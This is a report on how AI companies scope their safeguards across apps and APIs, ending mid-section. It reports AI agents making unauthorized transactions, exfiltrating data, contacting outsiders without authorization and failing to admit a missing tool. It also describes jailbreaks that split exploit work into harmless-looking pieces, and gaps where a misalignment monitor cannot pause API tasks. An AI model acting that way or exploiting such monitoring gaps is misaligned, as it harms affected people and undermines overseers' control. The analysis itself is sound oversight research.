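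With this design, the second stage can't catch anything the probe misses. If, hypothetically, the probe flagged 95% of harmful conversations and the second stage blocked 95% of those, the whole system would stop only about 90%. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's two stages together caught essentially every harmful example in the company's own coverage test. Anthropic tested each model with the classifiers deployed on that model, so the result doesn't apply to other Claude models. Sonnet 5's safeguards, for instance, missed some of the forbidden requests in a related test.

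Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of harmful exchanges, then added attacks from its automated red teamers. It weighted the data toward long agentic tasks because these make large-scale abuse possible.

The classifiers block uses that Anthropic prohibits for everyone. For general customers, they also block "high-risk dual-use" techniques, which defenders also use but which help attackers more. Fable 5.1 will look for vulnerabilities in source code for any user, but the classifiers block the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable files that software companies ship. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often don't.

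Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of probably benign requests that the classifiers deliberately block in case a few are harmful. The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks (prompts that trick a safeguard), because an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only low-risk material. The Terminal-Bench gap is one downside of this margin.

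### The exceptions behind "on most interfaces"

The September card says fallback applies "on most interfaces". An Anthropic help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers 5.1, helps clarify that phrase. It says automatic switching applies in Claude on the web, mobile and desktop, and in Claude Cowork, Claude Code, Claude Design, Claude for Microsoft 365 and Claude Tag. Anthropic describes this list as "everywhere you can use" the two models, then adds that the API works differently.

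| Surface and setting | What happens to a flagged request | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| The eight listed products, by default | An Opus model answers | A notice, and a label naming the model that answered |
| The same products, switching turned off | The conversation pauses | A choice between editing the message and sending it to a less capable model |
| Claude API, by default | No model answers | Whatever the developer's software does with a refusal |
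| Claude API, fallback configured | A permitted fallback model answers | Whatever the developer shows; the response to the developer names the model |

So the API is the stricter surface for Fable 5.1 too, as it was for Fable 5.

In its June launch post, Anthropic promised without qualification that Opus 4.8 would automatically handle flagged requests and that users would be informed. Heloir Yan objects in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that this is true only where Anthropic controls the software the user sees. That seems right. The September wording is more accurate, although a reader still needs the help page to understand it.

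According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a block arrives as a normal, successful response with the stop reason "refusal". If a developer's software checks only for errors, it will treat the block as a success, and the user may get a blank answer if the block came before any output. A block can also come partway through a response, in which case the developer should discard the partial text.

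The API returns a category for the block, such as "cyber" or "bio". Anthropic explains in a billing guide that the model's own refusals produce the same stop reason as classifier blocks, but that the category identifies the classifier responsible. API customers can therefore check which layer of protection stopped a request, at least when the refusal falls into a named category.

Fallback on the API also depends on the platform. In June, Anthropic could retry a refused request on its own servers for customers of the Claude API and Claude Platform on AWS. Its later documentation lists the Claude API and an Anthropic-managed version on Google Cloud. On Amazon Bedrock, customers resend the request themselves, and AWS documents how to do so at a reduced price. These instructions are decent evidence that the classifiers run on Bedrock, since otherwise customers would have no refused requests to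 resend.

Outside testers can unknowingly measure different systems when they run the same test script on different platforms. *Fallbacks*, documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, warns that the fallback setting has no effect on Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Azure. The script would therefore measure Fable with Opus as its fallback on Anthropic's API, but Fable with refusals left in place on Bedrock, and the two scores could differ a good deal.

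According to the help page, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and content from connected services. Injected text can therefore trigger a switch to an older model, which the prompt injection tests had left unclear. In Anthropic's apps, the model picker then stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back.

### The configuration behind each claim

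Anthropic's claims about these models come from several configurations, and some claims that look contradictory are simply about different ones.

| Claim | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 Firefox trials | Mythos 5.1 on the API, safeguards off |
| Fable 5 made no progress on cyber tasks (June) | Fable 5 with classifiers on, no fallback and no attempts to evade the classifiers |
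| Contractors got no working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone | Fable 5.1 with classifiers on, and deliberate attempts to evade them |
| Mythos 5.1 falls short of Anthropic's higher biology threshold | The final Mythos 5.1 in some tests, an earlier version without trained refusals in others |
| Fable 5.1 gives no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8 | No published capability scores for Fable 5.1; an inference from how often the classifiers fire |

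The Firefox test evaluates the model itself rather than a deployed product. Anthropic gave Opus 5 known crashes in an old version of Firefox's JavaScript engine, without the browser's sandbox, and asked it to turn one into a program that could steal a secret. It succeeded in 131 of 250 trials. On a second benchmark, built from flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs. Anthropic cautions that scores on this benchmark with every safeguard off may not be comparable with leaderboard entries for other companies' models as deployed.

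The robustness tests concern the classifiers. In Anthropic's internal test, an AI attacker that hasn't been trained to refuse has 400 calls to get Fable to complete a task such as encrypting a victim's files. The attacker learns when the classifiers have blocked it and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. Fable 5.1 held up about as well as Fable 5.

Outside contractors tried harder tasks. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for publicly documented flaws, and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic judged that one was permitted patching work and that in the other ten the testers had split the job into pieces that looked harmless individually. Six of those ten produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers got one with help from a second, less capable model. 10a Labs sent over 6,700 prompts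 and couldn't produce anything an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 questions.

This is fairly strong evidence about Fable 5.1 with its classifiers running, but it doesn't apply to products or endpoints without them. Anthropic also doesn't name the product or platform the contractors used, so a customer on another company's cloud has to assume that the same classifiers run there with the same settings.

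Near the start of the biology chapter, Anthropic states that all the evaluations in the section used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1. But a few pages later it explains that several scores come from an earlier, "helpful-only" snapshot, because trained refusals would have made the model look less capable than it is. The expert panels therefore mostly rated a version of the model that no customer can use.

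### Whether Fable adds anything to Opus 4.8

The classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, and flagged requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic infers that Fable 5.1 should therefore perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. It concludes that Fable 5.1 provides no uplift (additional help to an attacker) and leaves the model out of the capability results.

The second premise is false on the API by default, but this doesn't weaken the conclusion, because a refused request helps an attacker even less than an answer from Opus 4.8. Customers who configure fallback can choose Opus 5 instead, since Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists both models as permitted targets for Fable 5.1. Choosing Opus 5 shouldn't give an attacker anything new, because it has its own classifiers and anyone can already call it directly.

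The first premise is more problematic. The classifiers are built to block exploit building, which all the published capability tests involve, sometimes after finding a flaw first. But Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, and Fable itself should answer those requests with its full ability. The premise therefore gives no reason to expect the performance of Opus 4.8 on that work.

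How much this matters depends on how much better the newer weights are at finding flaws. One of Anthropic's tests measures finding a flaw separately from exploiting it. Across a large set of open-source projects, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, against 80.0% for Mythos 5 and 79.4% for Opus 5. It was well ahead only at exploitation, with the top score on 17 targets against 4 for Opus 5. So Fable 5.1 probably gives attackers little help in finding flaws beyond what they already get from Opus 5, which is public and has the same permission. That is a reasonable defense of the policy, but the card's argument instead relies on fallback and compares Fable with Opus 4.8.

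Anthropic had already made this second argument in June. Days after Fable 5's launch, Amazon researchers reported prompts that got around the classifiers. The model identified several vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models until the end of the month. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration. It also retrained the classifier to block the reported technique more than 99% of the time. By September it had decided to allow source-code searches for everyone, so at least some of what those prompts got Fable 5 to do may now be permitted.

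In the same June post, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" because of its safeguards. That claim is about Fable, but the weights do have those capabilities. The Mythos results are therefore a better guide to what a user could get where the classifiers are missing, as they were for nearly a year on the platforms where contractors rate answers. For exploiting Firefox, that would mean 245 successes in 250 trials.

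### Claude Security

Anthropic limits "direct" access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers, but every Claude Enterprise customer can use the model indirectly through the code scanner Claude Security. According to the *Claude Security* product page, these customers don't need access through the Cyber Verification Program, which Anthropic uses to vet security professionals.

At its public beta launch, Claude Security used Opus 4.7, whose blocking classifiers could interrupt the work. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* directed affected organizations to the verification program. In August 2026, Anthropic let Enterprise customers run scans on Mythos 5, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*.

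The product's design provides most of the protection against misuse. A customer connects a code repository, and Anthropic (2026) said on social media that "the model runs behind the scan and returns findings only". Suggested patches open in Claude Code, on whichever models the customer's team already uses, and a person has to approve each one. The customer never has an open-ended conversation with Mythos, so they have little opportunity to ask for an exploit. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access for AI-Assisted Security Audits* reports that the model would also refuse a request to carry out an attack such as stealing data.

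A restricted interface can be a good safeguard, and here it may be better than a classifier because it doesn't depend on guessing users' intentions. A customer could still get something valuable from it by connecting a copy of an open-source project that other companies depend on and receiving a list of its flaws. Since September, however, Fable 5.1 has offered the general public much the same service. The difference between Claude Security and the public model was greater in late August, when Fable 5 still blocked searches for vulnerabilities in source code and Claude Security performed them with the more permissive configuration of the same weights.

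Ordinary Enterprise customers benefit from Mythos scans, but they can do much less with the model than vetted users can. The name "Mythos" alone would therefore mislead a reader, because it suggests a model with relaxed safeguards that only vetted users can reach. It is unclear whether any blocking classifiers run inside the scan. Anthropic has also released a Claude Security plugin for all Claude Code users, but the August announcement offered Mythos scans only to Enterprise plans, so the plugin may not use Mythos.

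### The biology classifier since 2025

Anthropic introduced its first blocking classifiers of this kind in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, under protections it called AI Safety Level 3. Its report on those protections defined their scope by subject, as a narrow set of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that definition does not show which products and endpoints they covered.

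In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow selection of bioweapons queries was enough, because well-resourced groups might want help with risky research and the models had become better at real laboratory problems. Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch and retrained it. The company reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% "across our product surfaces" and that everyday questions about symptoms or lab results now mostly get through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked and now go to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

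The phrase "our product surfaces" limited the claim in practice. Anthropic announced on August 7 that Fable 5 users would "now" see fewer fallbacks, but according to its help page, the new classifier reached Anthropic's own apps and platform on August 6, with Amazon Bedrock, Claude Platform on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry "to follow". So for a time, a clinic using Fable 5 through Bedrock still had the older, stricter classifier after claude.ai had switched to the new one. The help page still listed the cloud platforms as "to follow" after Anthropic updated it for Fable 5.1, so either the rollout took weeks or nobody had revised that line.

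In the September card, Anthropic wrote that it was deploying Fable 5.1 with "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5", which could mean the version from Fable 5's launch or the August version. It probably means the August version, since the help page has a single description for both models.

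## OpenAI's safeguards in ChatGPT and in the API

OpenAI sells GPT-6 Astra under one name in ChatGPT, in Codex and through its API, whereas Anthropic gives its model a different name when it changes the safeguards. Readers therefore have to look in the text of OpenAI's documents for any differences in safeguards among the three. Most of that text is in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published on September 3 and updated on three later dates that month.

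OpenAI precisely states the scope of one safeguard, a monitor for misconduct by the model itself, but doesn't name the products covered by most of the others.

| Safeguard | Products OpenAI names | How OpenAI words the scope |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | None | A property of the model |
| Stricter trained refusals | None | Accounts "assessed as higher risk" |
| Biology and cyber monitors | None | "All conversations" |
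| Activation classifiers | None | "Higher risk use cases" |
| Misalignment monitor | ChatGPT, Codex, Responses API | Does not cover the Chat Completions API |
| Alerts from that monitor | ChatGPT, Codex, API | Enterprise customers who set them up |
| Account enforcement | API, for one feature | Practices "vary by product surface" |
| Extra protections for teenagers | ChatGPT, for break reminders | Users known or predicted to be under 18 |

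Apart from the alerts, OpenAI does not describe these safeguards separately for business plans. It says enterprise customers had one additional control at launch, which kept Astra off in their workspaces until an administrator enabled it.

Astra has more than one set of trained refusals, so two people using the same product can get different trained behavior. OpenAI trained a second, stricter boundary that refuses most of the dual-use cyber work the model normally allows, and it applies this boundary to accounts it considers higher risk. It trained a similar one for biology. It is reasonable to describe trained refusals without naming a product, because they are in the weights, but OpenAI has to assess an account before it can apply a stricter boundary. That is presumably easier in ChatGPT than behind another company's app.

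### When the misalignment monitor flags a task

The misalignment monitor looks for signs that an agent is exceeding its instructions, for example by transferring sensitive data without authorization or making destructive changes nobody requested. The card is more specific than OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which makes a claim about "all tool-using inference". In the card, OpenAI names Codex, ChatGPT and the Responses API, and excludes Chat Completions, another interface developers can use to reach the model.

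OpenAI says it excludes Chat Completions because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. This fits the broader claim only if nothing on Chat Completions counts as tool-using inference. The wording leaves open whether the model can use tools there with its reasoning turned off. If it can, "all" is too strong. The card is the safer source for developers.

In ChatGPT and Codex, the process works like this:

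1. The monitor reads the agent's chain of thought (its written reasoning), its actions, and the conversation's inputs and outputs. It works alongside the agent and doesn't approve actions in advance, so harm can occur before it intervenes.
2. If it detects a potentially high-severity problem, the system can automatically pause or end the conversation.
3. After a pause, the user may see an explanation and a record of the agent's actions, and can decide whether it is safe to resume.
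4. If the user resumes, the monitor stays on.

OpenAI's own text supports secondary reports that a flagged task pauses in ChatGPT but stops in the API. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the card, says that users in ChatGPT or Codex may be asked to review the action before continuing, and that on "other surfaces like the API, the task will stop." OpenAI repeated the rule on the launch page and added in the card that conversations stopped through the API cannot be resumed. Developers' software therefore has to handle tasks that end partway through.

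But some API tasks continue after the monitor flags them. The Responses API can link requests by keeping the model's reasoning from one to the next, or by using WebSockets, a type of connection that stays open. If a developer uses neither, each request arrives without an identifier linking it to earlier ones. OpenAI says the monitor still checks these requests and can send alerts about them, but can't assemble them into a complete record of the task or pause the task automatically.

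| Route to Astra | Monitored? | After a serious flag |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex | Yes | The task pauses or ends, and the user may be able to resume it |
| Responses API, with persistent reasoning or WebSockets | Yes | The task stops and cannot resume |
| Responses API, with neither | Yes, one request at a time | The system can send an alert but cannot pause the task |
| Chat Completions API | No | Not applicable |

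On the API route in the third row, an agent could continue after a flag unless the customer's own software or staff stopped it. This is easy to overlook because the short version of the rule suggests that the API is always stricter. The alerts go out through webhooks, automatic messages to a server that the customer chooses, so they help only customers who have configured them. OpenAI doesn't give the share of API traffic that falls into the third or fourth row, so the size of the gap in practice is hard to judge.

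Letting the user decide whether to resume makes sense when the agent may have misread that user's wishes. It is a weaker safeguard when the likely victim is someone else. If an agent has started probing another company's server because that would help finish the job, the user may be happy for it to continue. The system can also end a conversation, and OpenAI may reserve that for such cases, but it doesn't explain what determines whether the system pauses or ends a conversation.

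OpenAI describes the customer-facing monitor as similar to the one it uses on its own staff's work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes that internal system as having activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and automated investigation, followed by a human response. The word "similar" doesn't establish that customers' traffic goes through every layer. According to the card, the internal monitor pages people who can stop the work, while in ChatGPT and Codex the system pauses the task and may leave the next decision to the user.

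### Biology and cyber filters

A separate set of monitors checks for misuse by users. OpenAI uses a two-tier system for "all conversations". A fast classifier first determines whether the content concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoner, compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

Activation classifiers, which are probes like Anthropic's, can act earlier, holding back the text while the model is still writing if they detect signs that harmful content is coming. A separate check then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. Unlike the pause of a whole task described above, this pause requires no decision from the user.

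Taken literally, "all conversations" covers the API as well as ChatGPT. But OpenAI doesn't list any products, so it is again unclear whether the claim covers Azure and Bedrock. OpenAI limits activation classifiers to "higher risk use cases", which is harder to interpret because it doesn't define the term. It could refer to subjects, accounts or products.

OpenAI compared its filters in dots and Codex by running cyber requests through Astra in both setups. Dots, launched on September 29, are always-on agents that run on Astra and follow up with users through ChatGPT, text message, email and Slack. The filters blocked 92% of exploit-development and red-teaming requests in each setup. For high-risk cyber activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. These results are better evidence than a general statement that the safeguards are the same everywhere, but OpenAI reports no comparable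 test of ChatGPT against the API.

The limits on cyber work vary far more between users than between ChatGPT and the API. With the default safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's access level for vetted defenders. The model is still restricted for vetted users. On a test of arbitrary advanced cyber requests, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5%.

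Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, shows what the model can do when OpenAI lifts some or all of its blocks. An ordinary ChatGPT or API user would get much less of that capability. In its September 1 post, OpenAI wrote that the Astra results shown reflected Daybreak Blue access. On the launch page two days later, it wrote that it had tested the model on ExploitBench without production safeguards. These statements could describe the same run or two separate ones.

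### Accounts and end users

When an account crosses a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it more closely, apply stricter blocking, restrict its access to advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or ban it. The thresholds and practices vary by product, but OpenAI doesn't say which products are stricter. Publishing exact thresholds could help attackers stay below them, so some vagueness is defensible. OpenAI also doesn't say which responses are available in each product, though that would probably be safe to disclose.

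For API accounts that serve many people, OpenAI offers a safety identifier, a field where the developer can pass a code for each end user. If one person keeps asking a tutoring app for help with a toxin, OpenAI can then act against that person without affecting the app's other users.

The identifier works only if the developer sends it. OpenAI writes that customers "can include" it, so the card describes it as optional. Without it, OpenAI would presumably have to either act against the developer's whole account or leave the account alone.

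### From GPT-5 to GPT-6.2

OpenAI already treated API users separately in its August 2025 GPT-5 card, which also described identifiers that developers could pass for their end users. Readers of later cards often had to go back to it. In the December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI calls its safety approach "largely the same" as the one in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. The earlier API provisions probably still applied, but "largely" allows for unspecified changes, so the statement doesn't confirm that any particular provision did.

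In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking became OpenAI's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high cyber capability. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card*, a news summary, reports that the safeguards extended the approach used for GPT-5.3 Codex and applied to the model in both ChatGPT and the API. If OpenAI used the same wording, it stated the safeguards' scope by listing the products covered, but its own wording may have been narrower.

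OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, but reportedly held back API access at first because API deployments need different safeguards. According to NeuronFeed, OpenAI added a supplementary section on API-specific safeguards to the system card on April 24. Copies saved before that date lack this section, so their readers could easily assume that the safeguards described for ChatGPT apply to GPT-5.5 in general.

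The delay is good evidence that safeguards built for ChatGPT may not be adequate for the API. The Astra card suggests one reason besides shared accounts and unlinked requests. OpenAI controls the interface in ChatGPT and can ask a person there to review an action, but it doesn't control the interface in a customer's product.

By July 2026, differences between models mattered as much as differences between products. OpenAI described the safeguards for the GPT-5.6 family (Sol, Terra and Luna) as "adapted to each model's capability profile". For instance, it first used activation classifiers on Sol and Terra, and the Astra card doesn't mention them for Luna.

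On September 22 OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra card on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models. OpenAI rated them High for cyber capability, one level below Astra's Critical, and gave them the safeguards from the GPT-5.6 card. The misalignment monitor was new with Astra, and OpenAI had announced it for "Astra-class models". The two cheaper models therefore probably launched without it, but a reader could assume they have it because the same card describes the monitor and reports their results. A company that switched from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6 Sol to save money may have lost the monitor without changing products.

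This may have changed for Sol on November 17, when OpenAI released its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI now rates both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's framework calls for stronger protections at that level, so GPT-6.2 Sol should have more of them than GPT-6 Sol did. Scope statements about GPT-6 Sol therefore may not apply to GPT-6.2 Sol.

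### The configuration behind OpenAI's safety tests

OpenAI's main tests of disallowed content, called Production Benchmarks, use difficult conversations representative of real traffic. The score is the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI runs these tests "on the model without system-level safeguards" to check the model's underlying behavior. It therefore presents the results as facts about the model, although readers might assume from the name that the tests measure ChatGPT in production.

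OpenAI reports one score where Anthropic reports two, so a reader can't tell how much ChatGPT's system prompt changes the result. OpenAI ran the tests on its launch page in a research environment or through the API, and it warns there, only in general terms, that production ChatGPT may give slightly different output because of its system prompts and tools.

OpenAI's tests also differ in how much reasoning the model uses. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting it deploys, because that setting accounts for the vast majority of usage, and capability tests at the highest. For Astra, however, it reports several alignment results at maximum reasoning effort. A refusal score and an alignment score for the same model may therefore come from different reasoning settings. The GPT-5.5 card, as quoted by 4o4-ai, describes evaluations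 in "an offline setting", which also limits what its results cover. OpenAI used most of GPT-5.5's safety results for GPT-5.5 Pro as well, and tested Pro separately only in certain cases.

When OpenAI repeats a number from a system card elsewhere, it can leave out which configuration it tested. In its September 1 post, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of cyber jailbreak requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not state the configuration. OpenAI explains in the card that its jailbreak tests target the main model without the safeguards used in production. The monitors should catch some of what the model lets through, so probably fewer than 8.5% of these attacks would succeed in ChatGPT.

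Some of the card's tests include safeguards. OpenAI measured teen safety with its under-18 protections in place, and Gray Swan tested a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" against hidden instructions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, a safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the biology requests it was supposed to refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of these setups matches ChatGPT or the API. Four private red-teaming companies used a special testing API that gave them feedback ordinary customers don't get about blocking decisions at different stages. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. Since the feedback made their job easier, that result is probably a fair guide for any product or endpoint with the same filters.

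OpenAI's closest equivalent to Anthropic's two columns is a test of agents in workplace software such as email and sales tools. OpenAI ran it with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions about when the agent must ask for approval. The figures are the share of cases with an unintended outcome, in scenarios that OpenAI deliberately made difficult.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
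|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

OpenAI labels the version with the policy "default for users". On the launch page, OpenAI describes the policy as a protection normally deployed to users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, which is for workplace tasks. The columns without the policy are therefore the relevant ones for developers who build agents on the API, unless they write similar instructions. Unauthorized transactions were about five times as common for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy. The policy matters much less for Astra, which is more careful than Sol when neither has it. Astra without the policy also did better overall than Sol with it.

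OpenAI's deception tests also resemble the API more than ChatGPT. OpenAI ran them without a standard developer prompt that discourages deception and is "present in all first-party surfaces", including ChatGPT. In one test, the model gets a task that requires search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this in 77.8% of cases and Astra in 1.6%. The Sol figure doesn't measure ChatGPT's behavior and is more worrying for API customers who used Sol without comparable instructions.

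A model's name may not be enough to identify which product a score applies to. In a footnote to its benchmark tables, OpenAI writes that "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in the API, Codex and ChatGPT Work, and that the version in ChatGPT's ordinary chat is slightly different. The difference probably comes from an August update to Sol in ChatGPT, so the same name may cover two sets of weights. The effect may be small, but the Sol scores in those tables aren't strictly for the model that most ChatGPT users were talking to.

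An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why a developer should test a model both with and without its filters. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes how the nonprofit gave several versions of the model a task about evading screening, which they were supposed to refuse. An early version with the biology classifiers off rarely refused. The versions with full production safeguards refused every time, so testing only the production setup would have missed the weakness. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6. The new version with the classifiers off refused every request on the task, and OpenAI released the model 11 days later.

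## Google, xAI and Meta: where the model is sold and where its safeguards run

Google's recent model cards have a Distribution section that lists the products and endpoints where the model is available. Readers usually need Google's safety reports or developer documentation to find out where a particular filter runs.

Google began giving fuller details on distribution and intended uses with Gemini 3, and wrote in the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) that it hoped they would help developers build responsibly. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists distribution channels including the Gemini app, Vertex AI (Google Cloud's platform for AI developers), Google AI Studio and the Gemini API. The list in the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card*, from May, includes AI Mode in Google Search, where many people may not realize they are using a Gemini model.

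The entries can be hard to compare across cards. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, from August, lists "Gemini App - Spark" where the earlier cards list "Gemini App". The new wording seems to limit the model to one feature of the app. The card also lists the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform instead of Vertex AI, probably because Google renamed the service.

Google attaches documentation to each entry in the list, so a reader can find the safeguards by opening each product's pages. This lets Google update a product's documentation without reissuing the card, but it leaves the reader to match each product to its safeguards. Google's safeguard claims also differ in scope. The claims in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) and the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) are about a model. Google's (2026) update on its responsible AI work describes monitoring for a group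 of products, and its *Safety settings* page for developers covers a single endpoint.

| Document | Safeguard | What the claim is about | Products named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Think card | "Product-level mitigations such as safety filtering" | The model | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro framework report | Guardrails that "may include" filters | The model | None |
| Responsible AI update | Detection of misuse | "Our consumer products" | None individually |
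| *Safety settings* | Fixed and adjustable filters | One endpoint | Gemini API |

### Guardrails for Gemini 3 Pro

Google's Frontier Safety Framework helps explain why so many of the company's claims are about models. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model or system could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. Google tests each frontier model against these levels and uses the results to decide how much protection it needs. Google therefore starts with what the model can do and considers products later.

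Gemini 3 Pro reached none of the levels in November 2025, although it passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Google launched it with precautionary mitigations against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company says it deploys "multiple guardrails", which "may include" query filters, fine-tuning, and the filtering and processing of inputs.

That sentence lists fine-tuning, which affects every surface, with filters that may run on only some. The words "may include" also don't commit Google to using any one of these guardrails for Gemini 3 Pro. The section on mitigations names no app, API or cloud service, so a developer can't tell from it whether a request through Vertex AI passes through the same filters as one typed into the Gemini app.

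Google says it defends against prompt injection with classifiers, the removal of suspicious links, user confirmations and notifications to end users. In the Gemini app, Google can ask a person to confirm before an agent sends an email. On the API, the developer's software controls what the user sees, so a confirmation appears only if the developer builds one. At least some of these defenses must therefore be specific to certain products, although Google lists them as mitigations for the model. Google refers readers to a blog post from June 2025 for details, which it published five months before the report.

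Google also says it decides how and when to deploy mitigations based on "a variety of factors", giving the model's capability and threat modeling as examples. The product isn't one of the examples, though the list is plainly not meant to be complete.

The tests in the report don't correspond to any product either. In the cyber tests, Google gave the model command-line tools and web search, allowed 75 attempts at each challenge, and counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt worked. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in the older set, and none of 13 newer ones that simulate a complete attack. A customer can infer little from these results about what the Gemini app would allow.

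Outside groups tested a similar, earlier version of the model. Google calls their results a baseline for predicting how safety will improve "as we deploy further mitigations", which suggests that the testers faced fewer safeguards than the public does. Google gives no figure for how often the launch guardrails stop harmful requests in any product or endpoint.

Google's manipulation experiment resembles use of the API more than use of the Gemini app. Google instructed the model to move participants toward a chosen position and supplied manipulative techniques it could use. A company that builds a chatbot on the API can write instructions like these, whereas Google writes the instructions for the Gemini app. Google found no significant difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in how well they changed participants' beliefs and behavior, and neither model came near its alert threshold.

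### Deep Think's scores from the Gemini app

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released in August 2025, is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. A note on method in its card is unusually specific about the configuration tested: "All Gemini scores are sampled from the Gemini App."

The benchmark scores are therefore results for one product, although Google reports them in a model card. Deep Think scored 34.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and 99.2% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 21.6% and 88.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores reflect whatever system prompt, filters and limits the app had at the time. A developer who ran the same questions through an API might get slightly different scores, for the same reason that Claude's refusal rates change without claude.ai's system prompt.

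Safety filters probably have little effect on a mathematics score, since few would block an algebra problem. The comparison with other companies' models is less exact, because Google took some of their scores from public leaderboards. Comparing Deep Think with OpenAI's o3 therefore means comparing Google's app with a model tested in some other setup.

The safety results in the same card come from different configurations.

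| Result in the Deep Think card | Configuration |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, coding and knowledge benchmarks | The Gemini app |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | A preliminary version, without the launch mitigations |
| Content safety compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Automated tests during development; no product named |
| Red teaming of the mitigations | No product named and no figures given |

Google ran the dangerous capability tests on a version with a slightly different thinking prompt and a different serving setup from the released one. It believes these differences don't meaningfully affect its assessment, which seems reasonable for the prompt. But the change to the serving setup was meant to handle longer answers better, so the released version may have been a little more capable on long tasks than the one Google tested. Leaving out the mitigations, on the other hand, makes the product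 look more dangerous than it was.

Those mitigations mattered more for Deep Think than for Gemini 3 Pro, because Google couldn't rule out that Deep Think had reached its critical level for weapons of mass destruction. The decision to release it rested on a safety case, an internal argument that the mitigations dealt with the risks Google had identified. Google describes them as follows:

- Interventions in the model and the surrounding system stop it from giving dangerous help, and rate limits restrict how much anyone can extract.
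- An automated system reviews usage after the fact and flags possible misuse.
- Human reviewers, including weapons experts, examine the flagged prompts and answers.
- Google can disable the accounts responsible for the worst cases.

Google reasons in part that building such a weapon takes a long time and many interactions, which gives the company many chances to notice. This argument is strongest where Google can see all of a person's conversations and link them to one account, as it can in its own app. It is weaker where many people use the model through another company's account, or where nobody stores the conversations. The card doesn't list the surfaces that offer Deep Think, so a reader can't tell whether the safety case had to cover those situations. If Google wrote the safety case for the Gemini app alone, the company would need to review it before offering the model elsewhere.

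### Filters that are off by default

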